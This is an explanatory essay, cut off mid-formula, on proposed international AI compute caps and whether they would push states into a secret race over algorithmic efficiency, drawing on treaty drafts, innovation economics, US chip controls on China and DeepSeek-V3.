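# Compute caps and the hidden race in algorithmic efficiency

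## Compute caps and the argument that they start a hidden race

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that states or companies may use to build artificial intelligence. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties around such a cap, mostly out of fear that much stronger AI systems would escape human control. A cap stops developers from building stronger systems by using computing power beyond the limit, but they can still look for algorithms that do more with the same computing power.

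Because of that gap, some argue that a cap low enough to constrain states would lead rivals to compete less over chips and more, in secret, over algorithms. States with many able researchers would then gain on states with many chips. A state that expects this will take it into account when deciding whether to sign, and a state that has signed will wonder what algorithms the others are developing.

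### What compute is and why treaties would limit it

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers by doing arithmetic on example data until the network does its job well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Large training runs take 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) or more.

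Chips are rated differently, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures their speed. Multiplying that speed by running time gives total FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the field's usual reference chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, calculated that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s would need less than twelve days.

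More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and developers have bought it for that reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

Data and algorithms matter too, but both are information. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Anthony Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy and easily crosses borders. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to make. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of earlier proposals, repeats a common description of compute in this literature as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find and count chips, and a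 government can prevent someone from getting them.

Advanced chips are easier to track because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and nobody could compile a comparable register of ideas.

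MIRI objects to limiting dangerous capabilities directly, rather than compute, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. A developer can estimate the FLOP before training, but compute is only a proxy for risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler warn in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, which may weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk.

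### Algorithmic efficiency and the shrinking limit

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. It rises when someone finds a better network design or training procedure. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines "algorithmic improvement" to cover discoveries used either to build an advanced system with less compute, data, time or money, or to build a more capable one.

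Researchers measure a single method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate of 7.2 for the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. By that estimate, a transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs as well as an older design trained with 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

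Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is relative to a fixed baseline, such as the best methods of the year in which a treaty takes effect. Suppose it triples every year. Scher and colleagues use that rate, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports a range of 3 to 60 times a year. With the cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest legal run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, 9 × 10²⁴ after two and 243 × 10²⁴ after five. To hold effective compute steady, negotiators must cut the cap to a third of its level each year, which brings it to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 4 × 10²¹ after five. A cap that negotiators lower in steps like this is a tightening cap.

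The same arithmetic applies to small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored buildings. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an equally strict allowance would be about five chips after one year, under two after two years, and less than one during the third. They recognize that if research continues at its historical pace, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

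### Three things a cap can limit

People use "compute cap" for three different rules, and the argument about a hidden race comes out differently under each.

A training-run cap limits the FLOP used to train a single model, but not how many models a state trains or how many chips it owns. A state with a million chips may do many training runs just under the cap and use the rest of its hardware for experiments or for serving finished models to customers.

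A chip cap limits the total hardware that a state holds or that the world's factories produce. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production quotas among their tools. Because a chip cap affects every use of chips, including commercial services, it is by far the most expensive of the three for a country with a large AI industry.

A research-compute cap limits experimental compute, which is used to test ideas rather than for a product's final training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looks at two versions. One limits how many operations a researcher or company can use in each period, and the other limits how much hardware they can use at once, but not for how long. A team can get around the hardware limit by running its experiments for longer. Under the operations limit, waiting only brings the next period's allowance, so the team has to design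 experiments that need fewer operations.

If a country has ten times as many chips as its rival, a training-run cap leaves it with a tenfold advantage in experiments. A chip cap that gives both countries the same total removes that advantage. An equal cap on research compute also removes it, but lets the country earn money with its remaining chips.

### The proposals and their numbers

Most published proposals centre on a training-run cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sources on international AI agreements and found that four give a figure, including *A Narrow Path* (2025), a policy plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors.

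| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Ban on processing speed above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | no figure | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

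Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, which is listed as a ban in the comparison. Aguirre's 10²⁰ FLOP/s limits how fast a finished system may run, not the size of the cluster that trains it. Scher and colleagues add a ban at 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which determines whether a cap is binding, meaning that at least one party would use more compute without it. According to the comparison in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, frontier training runs in 2025 used ten to a hundred times more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁴ would have stopped every leading developer from training another model of that size, while a ban at 10²⁷ would have left them room for at least another tenfold increase. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds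 in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the lower threshold costs around a million dollars, so the strictest proposal would affect developers well beyond the largest companies.

In 2023, people who wanted a ban were close to a consensus on a threshold of 10²⁴. Miotti's draft treaty in *Taking control* (2023) uses this figure, which corresponds there to about the size of ChatGPT. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, the plan by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) for a single international laboratory, uses it too. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti also co-wrote, sets its ban a thousand times higher.

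Nearly all the drafters expected to lower the limit later. Miotti's treaty has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, because dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time". Hausenloy and colleagues also say that the limit should fall. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre would let an international agency lower it to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel that can act quickly, and suggest moving the limit when a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. Scher and colleagues also allow for changes, but rely mainly on restricting research so that algorithmic progress doesn't force the limit to keep falling. For *A Narrow Path*, the comparison lists only the figures. A later-stage rule appears in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI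 Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded. The brief uses the same licensing thresholds and lets a safety board define them.

The interval between reviews matters because effective compute keeps growing under a fixed cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute triples between yearly reviews. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, and over two months the rise would be about a fifth.

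No cap of this kind is in force. The compute thresholds that governments have written into law, such as the European Union's at 10²⁵ FLOP, impose duties on developers but do not by themselves forbid anything, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Part of the 2026 debate on pacing AI is therefore about preserving the option to impose a cap later. Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it, and Koopmanschap and Barten ask how low a threshold can be set before it becomes unenforceable.

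### The argument, premise by premise

No single author states the whole argument. Its parts come from the work of several people, most of whom favour a cap and raised these points as weaknesses in it to fix. The premise about talent and the two conclusions are inferences from those parts. The full argument is as follows.

1. The cap binds. At least one party to the treaty would use more compute if the treaty allowed it.

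2. Effort moves to algorithms. Capability comes from compute and from efficiency, so a developer who may not buy more of one puts money and people into the other. Scher and colleagues supply the reasoning when they defend their restrictions on research: a limit on only one of the two lets capabilities improve through the other.

3. The research can go on under the cap. New methods need testing, and tests need compute, but the premise says that they need little enough to fit beneath the limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* counted how many past innovations would have fit under various caps on research compute, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

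4. The research can be hidden. A better training method consists of knowledge and some code, with no factory or cooling plant for a satellite to photograph. Barnett adds that a state unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centres may be just as unwilling to let them into a classified research programme.

5. The race rewards talent more than chips. Imagine that one state can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a second only 10²⁵, but that the second has methods three times as efficient. Without a cap the first state leads, with effective compute of 10²⁶ against 3 × 10²⁵. Under a training-run cap of 10²⁴ both use the same compute, and the second leads by three to one.

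The kind of cap affects several of these steps. Premise 3 is easiest to satisfy under a training-run cap, which does not restrict experiments unless they are as large as a banned run. But premise 5 is harder to satisfy under that cap if good research depends on many experiments, because a compute-rich state (one with a large share of the world's AI chips) then keeps much of its advantage. It would lose that advantage only if the cap extended to total chips or to research.

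The conclusion about signing follows from premise 5. A compute-rich state that accepts a cap gives up some of its advantage in compute. A talent-rich state, one with many researchers able to improve frontier training methods, keeps its advantage, which may become more valuable. Under a tightening cap, the compute-rich state gives up more each time the cap is lowered. The states willing to sign a tightening cap may therefore be quite different from those that would accept a fixed one, and the number of chips a state has would be a poor predictor of whether it would sign either. Some states are rich in both compute and talent, which complicates the prediction.

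The conclusion about trust follows from premise 4. Inspectors can check compute but have to guess at algorithmic efficiency, the other factor in the product. Suppose a signatory secretly finds a tenfold improvement. It can pass every chip inspection while using 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that its rivals would need 10²⁵ FLOP to match. Its rivals have reason to suspect this even when it has not happened because, as Barnett notes, they need to verify that secret programmes do not exist. A tightening cap also gives states a reason to hide their discoveries. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the cap when a model shows that less compute is enough. A state that reveals its discovery would therefore lower the cap for everyone, including itself, but it can keep training at the old cap if it stays quiet.

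## Whether a binding cap turns effort towards better algorithms

The argument's second premise is that developers short of compute will turn to algorithms. Economists call this kind of response induced innovation. John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Historians later used the idea to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers, who were short of workers, adopted machines faster than their British competitors.

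### When scarcity leads to invention

In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2010) showed that labour scarcity encourages innovation only under certain conditions. When workers become scarce and expensive, a firm gains more from each worker it can do without, but it also has fewer workers to use a new technology and less profit to pay for one. Scarcity speeds up innovation if the new technology lowers the marginal product of labour (the extra output from one more worker), as a machine does when it takes over a worker's tasks. It slows innovation if the technology raises that product, as a better tool does. In most standard models of economic growth, technology raises the marginal product of labour.

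Algorithmic efficiency resembles the better tool, because it multiplies whatever compute the developer has. In Acemoglu's analysis of this case, scarcity encourages innovation only if firms find it hard to replace the scarce input. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can swap one input for another, and is zero when they need the two in fixed proportions. If it is one or higher, scarcity always discourages this kind of innovation. In the simplest, two-input version of the model, an elasticity of 0.5 means that scarcity encourages innovation only if the scarce input earns less than the other one. At 0.8, it must earn less than a quarter as much. Chips are a large part of a frontier developer's costs, so this condition is fairly hard to meet.

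A well-known test of induced innovation concerns energy, which became much more expensive in the 1970s. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study whether inventors responded to energy prices. According to his later summary in *Energy and Environmental Technology* (2015), a 10 per cent rise in energy prices led in the long run to 3.5 per cent more patents in eleven energy technologies, with a mean lag of 3.71 years. The quality of existing knowledge also affected patenting.

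The response also faded. In the 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp counted 36 solar energy patents by private American inventors for 1973 and 367 for 1977. By 1981, when energy prices peaked, the number had fallen to 208. He attributed much of the early decline in energy patenting to diminishing returns, and expected any burst of patenting after a policy change to be short-lived. If AI research behaved similarly, a cap would shift effort towards efficiency most in its first years.

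Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied household appliances and found that energy prices had no effect on the overall rate of innovation but did affect its direction for some products. Such a result is consistent with the argument about a hidden race, which requires only a shift in effort. But a cap that only redirects research would be much less worrying than one that also increases it.

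What people invent also depends on how the rule is written. Popp studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power plants. Until 1990, American law required new plants to install equipment able to remove 90 per cent of the gas, and inventors concentrated on making it cheaper. After Congress introduced tradable pollution permits, they concentrated on removing more of the gas. Similarly, a cap on FLOP would favour methods that need fewer operations, while a cap on chips would favour anything that gets more work out of each chip.

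### What a better algorithm is worth under a cap

Without a cap, spending on chips has risen as algorithms have improved. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* attributes this partly to a "performance effect", in which a better method raises the expected performance of a large training run and so makes the run a better investment. Spending on compute has grown more than a thousandfold in the deep-learning era, even though efficiency roughly tripled each year.

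Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar account in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He writes that frontier companies regularly find methods that multiply the value of their compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10, and that they spend all the savings on training smarter models.

Efficiency and compute are therefore complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. This counts against the premise, because taking away compute can make a better algorithm less valuable. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. A method that doubles efficiency then adds about six percentage points at any budget, so a cap on the budget doesn't change the benefit measured in tasks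 solved.

A cap may well reduce the financial benefit of better algorithms. Amodei compares a tenfold increase in compute to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. If customers pay disproportionately for the most capable models, a gain of six points at the top of the range brings in more revenue than the same gain lower down. If revenue grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power 0.3, cutting the largest run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce the value of doubling efficiency to a quarter of what it was. A company in that position might reasonably return to its investors the money it can no longer spend on chips.

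Governments in a military rivalry have a different reason to invest, because they care about their position relative to the other side. Once a treaty fixes compute for both, efficiency is one of the few ways left to get ahead or catch up, so they may fund the research even if its commercial return has fallen. The premise therefore depends more on rivalry than on scarcity, and it is more convincing for rival states than for commercial AI companies.

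### The other ways to improve a model

A developer under a cap can also work on data, inference (running the finished model), or copying stronger models. The more effort it puts into these, the less it has left for algorithms.

A developer can't get around a training-run cap by adding more data, because processing each additional token (a word or part of a word) takes compute. A developer already at the cap can add text only by making the model smaller or otherwise using less compute per token. However, choosing, cleaning and generating training text can improve a model without raising its FLOP count. This work is hard to separate from algorithmic research, and a discovery about data that produced a more capable system would count as an algorithmic improvement under the definition in Miotti's draft treaty.

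Inference could absorb far more compute. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and they improve when they are allowed to write more. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer its users, a thousand times the strictest proposed limit on a training run. A cap on training runs leaves all of that legal, so a state with plenty of compute could keep improving its systems by running them for longer. A cap on chips makes inference compete with training for the same hardware. Under either cap, models have to be taught to use the extra steps well, which again requires research on training methods. Scher and colleagues would limit some of this work by banning further training above 10²³ FLOP.

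Copying usually means distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks distillation mostly spreads existing capabilities to more developers and has little effect on the best performance anyone can reach. Under a treaty that binds everyone, the models worth copying would be those trained before the cap and those that rivals had trained within it, so a state could use distillation to catch up but could hardly pull ahead.

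Nobody has measured how effort would divide among these options. Under a training-run cap, inference would probably take the largest share of money, since compute-rich states would have idle chips they could legally use for it. They wouldn't have those idle chips under a chip cap, so the premise that a cap turns effort towards better algorithms is stronger in that case.

### Chinese research under American chip controls

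No treaty has capped compute, but the United States has restricted China's supply of it. The controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment began in October 2022, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes how the US government tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. If scarcity turns effort towards algorithms, Chinese researchers should be putting more effort into them.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this shift in scientific papers and software. For the papers, they searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints posted on arXiv, an online archive, from 2022 to December 2025. The search terms fell into six groups: compressing models, fine-tuning them efficiently, running them efficiently, saving training compute, saving memory, and running models on phones and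 other small devices. The group for training compute, for example, included "GPU-hours" and "compute budget". The researchers counted a paper if its title or abstract linked one of these topics to a limited resource.

Jin and colleagues then assigned papers to countries by the authors' institutions. For each quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese one and compared the result with the same difference in the third quarter of 2022, just before the controls. China's relative emphasis on these topics increased afterwards. They plot the increase by topic and quarter but don't give an overall figure for its size.

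The result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the comparison uses raw counts. Suppose China and the United States each produce 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's total doubles and the American total stays the same, China gains a lead of 100 efficiency papers, even though both countries still devote a tenth of their research to the subject. Something like this may have happened, since Jin and colleagues report that China has become the world's largest publisher of AI research. They also count every author separately, so a paper by ten people in China adds ten to the Chinese total. The data begin only three quarters before the controls, too short a period to show whether China was already moving in this direction.

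Four or five of the six topics also have little to do with a cap on training. Fitting a model onto a phone, for example, is useful whether or not anyone limits the size of training runs. The group on training compute comes closest to what a cap would encourage.

For the software, Jin and colleagues counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that someone makes in their own account, usually to use or change it. They compared activity in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised domestic chipmaking, and the three rounds of export controls. Around these events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one. The Chinese increase amounts to about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. The difference between the two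 series was largest around the export controls.

The researchers had no direct record of where users lived, so they assigned forks by time of day, with those up to hour 17 counted as Chinese and later ones as American. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's own records are, the Chinese series includes the European working day and much of the American morning. The release of DeepSeek-V3 in the weeks after the December 2024 controls also gave programmers everywhere a reason to copy Chinese code. In any case, forks show interest in open models rather than research on efficiency.

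Jin and colleagues describe all of these results as associations, and their design can't show that the controls caused them. Their study does offer some evidence against a hidden race, since China's AI sector became more open as the controls tightened. Alibaba released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024 with weights that anyone could download, and the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot also moved towards open releases. Jin and colleagues suggest that openness made Chinese developers less dependent on foreign technology, because many people could adapt and improve the models locally. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their hardware, particularly if they had smuggled chips.

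A treaty with a tightening cap would probably reverse this pattern, opening chips to inspection and leading companies to keep better methods secret. Chinese companies have so far been able to publish their methods without worrying that doing so would lead to a lower cap.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example of efficiency under the controls is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for sale in China under the first round of controls. The reported cost of $5.6 million covers the training run but not the research that preceded it.

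Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how DeepSeek's engineers adapted the model to the hardware. The H800's main handicap was the bandwidth of its connection to neighbouring chips, which Nvidia had cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. During training, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the arithmetic of a single layer of a network across several chips, because the chips must then exchange results constantly. Its engineers also wrote DualPipe, a schedule that reduces waiting by having chips calculate while data is in transit.

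Other techniques saved other resources, and only one of those below greatly reduces the number that most proposed treaties would limit.

| Technique | What it does | What it mainly saves | Effect on FLOP per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPipe | Overlaps calculation with communication | Time lost to slow links | None |
| 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) | Uses numbers half as long as the usual 16-bit ones | Memory and chip time | None |
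| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the record of earlier text that a running model keeps | Memory during use | Small |
| Mixture of experts | Uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token | Arithmetic | Large reduction |

Mixture of experts divides parts of a network into many smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 needs about 250 billion FLOP per training token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. A signatory to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would want this kind of improvement, because a developer under the cap could train a model like V3 on 4 trillion tokens but a model like Llama on only 0.4 trillion.

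It is also the technique least related to the H800's limitations. DeepSeek had already used mixture of experts and latent attention in its previous model, V2, and both save money on any chip. The clearest responses to the controls were DualPipe and the decision to avoid tensor parallelism, which mostly recovered performance that unrestricted chips already offered. Under a FLOP cap, they would let a developer finish training sooner but not train a stronger model.

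Many people nevertheless saw V3 as a product of scarcity. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* attributes the new efficient training methods in China directly to the controls. Bornstein and Bedi treat DeepSeek as a case study in what incentives can do. They want tradable permits for AI compute to encourage efficiency everywhere, with the aim of reducing emissions and helping smaller companies compete. People who draft AI treaties worry that limits on compute will encourage efficiency in this way.

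Amodei disagrees. He guesses that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year. V3 appeared a year or less after the American models he compares it with, and he judges it worse than them by a factor of about two in compute. He calculates that a training cost eight times lower would therefore have been normal, and calls V3 "on-trend at best". He adds that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, perhaps a half or a third as many as the major American companies, and concludes that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend the controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But Epoch AI also judged that V3's gain did not depart much from the usual trend.

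Whether V3 beat the trend depends a lot on the comparison. According to Epoch AI, V3 matched or exceeded Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute used for comparable models. At a threefold improvement each year, a tenfold gain takes about 25 months. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3, so by that measure V3 was far ahead of the trend. But Llama took a lot of compute to train for its time, because Meta chose not to use mixture of experts.

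MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much steeper trend. It follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates a tenfold gain takes seven to ten months, and V3 looks fairly ordinary. However, the trend covers only years after the controls began, so if scarcity did speed up research in China, the trend may already include some of that effect.

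Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, notes that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. A company short of money would look for cheaper methods under any export policy.

On balance, V3 fits the finding of Newell and colleagues about appliances. The chip controls clearly affected what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, most obviously with the slow links. There is much less evidence that the controls sped up algorithmic progress overall, because American companies with plenty of chips were finding large savings in the same period.

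### How a treaty would differ from export controls

Export controls have only partly limited Chinese companies' access to computing power. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) lists smuggling, poor oversight of chipmakers, delays that let Chinese companies stockpile chips, and chips that matched American performance despite the first rules. Brookings adds that a company can rent computing power in another country without owning a chip. The restrictions have also loosened at times. President Trump announced in December 2025 that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's more advanced H200, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. Congress was still working on a bill against diverted chips in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A well-enforced cap would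 put more pressure on developers than these controls did, so the Chinese experience may understate how far effort would shift towards better algorithms.

China could also respond by making its own chips. Chan describes an attempt to localise nearly every major part of the semiconductor supply chain. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Chipmakers' work is poor evidence about algorithms, but it does show that some of the effort went into chips. A treaty that limited the total number of chips would make such investment much less useful, and some of the money might go to algorithms instead.

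The controls constrained Chinese developers but not their American rivals, which has the opposite implication, because the Chinese developers could learn from what those rivals found. Jin and colleagues show that Chinese programmers used American open models extensively. In Amodei's view, DeepSeek's next model, R1, essentially replicated the approach of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense, so DeepSeek took much less risk in trying it.

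Under a mutual cap, no signatory could legally try new methods in training runs above the limit, so developers would have no example from runs of that size to follow. This would matter most for methods whose value appears only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review of past research which found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

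## How much algorithmic research needs large amounts of compute

If the largest advances need large amounts of compute, a cap would slow the search for better algorithms along with the training of larger models, and states would have less to race for. The argument's third premise is instead that enough of the research fits under the limit for algorithms to keep improving. This is the main technical dispute about the hidden race, and it involves two questions that are easy to confuse: how much compute it takes to find a better method, and how much it takes to benefit from one.

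### What past innovations cost to find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI examined how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models for side experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used. The table gives five examples, with the hardware converted to H100s.

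| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Network design behind most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Performs a central step of the Transformer with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
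| ZeRO | Spreads what a chip must remember during training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

These are small numbers. One H100 at its rated speed could repeat every experiment in the original Transformer paper in about eleven hours.

Barnett also found that about half of the 36 would have fit under a cap of eight H100s, which is half the hardware Scher and colleagues would let people keep outside monitored buildings. About half would also have fit under a cap set at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is a five-hundredth of the strictest proposed limit on a training run.

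The hardware limit is less strict than it sounds, because eight H100s could do as much computation as GPT-2's training required in about three days, and more than a hundred times as much in a year. A patient team could therefore have developed more than half of the 36 innovations on eight chips. The exceptions are methods like ZeRO, which need many chips at once but hardly any FLOP. Nine of the innovations used negligible FLOP. Many of these produce exactly the same result as an older method, only faster, so researchers can check them without training a whole model.

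However, the compute used to develop each new innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP. The amount of hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow progress.

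It isn't clear how much of this growth was necessary. Researchers with more hardware ran larger experiments, and some may have done so only because they could. The largest training runs also grew faster, by about five times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the typical innovation took less compute relative to the models it was meant to improve. And 10²⁴ FLOP is the total for all of a paper's experiments. A team could divide it into fifty runs of 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would all be legal under a training-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so only a cap on research compute would prevent this work.

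### What the count leaves out

Papers mostly report the experiments that worked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90 per cent on experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. If finding better methods took as little compute as the published experiments suggest, companies would hardly use nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs.

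Barnett accepts that his totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but he points out that researchers could have needed less, since people with less compute would run smaller experiments and give up on the unpromising ones sooner. His list excludes anything that companies kept secret, as well as improvements to post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. He also weights every innovation equally, so a minor adjustment counts for as much as the Transformer.

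The most important omission is probably testing whether small-scale results hold at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small experiments have misled the field at least once. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The rules gave too little to the text, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla.

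How much this matters depends on the kind of cap. Developers test a method at full scale to find out whether it will work in the final model. Under a training-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, no final model may use more compute than that, so the largest test anyone needs is legal. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars, so a hundred full-scale tests would cost about $100 million, which many governments could afford. Under a cap on total chips or on research compute, however, every full-scale test uses up part of a fixed allowance. Barnett's omission is therefore a serious problem for the third premise under those two caps, but a fairly minor one under a training-run cap, which is what most drafters propose.

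### Gains that grow with scale

Finding a method with little compute is not much use if it only helps in very large training runs. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of published models. They calculated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, nearly tripling in efficiency each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that figure in small-scale experiments but could not get close to it.

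They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern model with its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made a small Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before Transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total gain to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

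Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's lead grew with size. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a better one.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. A model's loss measures its errors, and the part of it that training can remove tends to fall as a power of compute, C:

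old method: loss = a × C^(−α)

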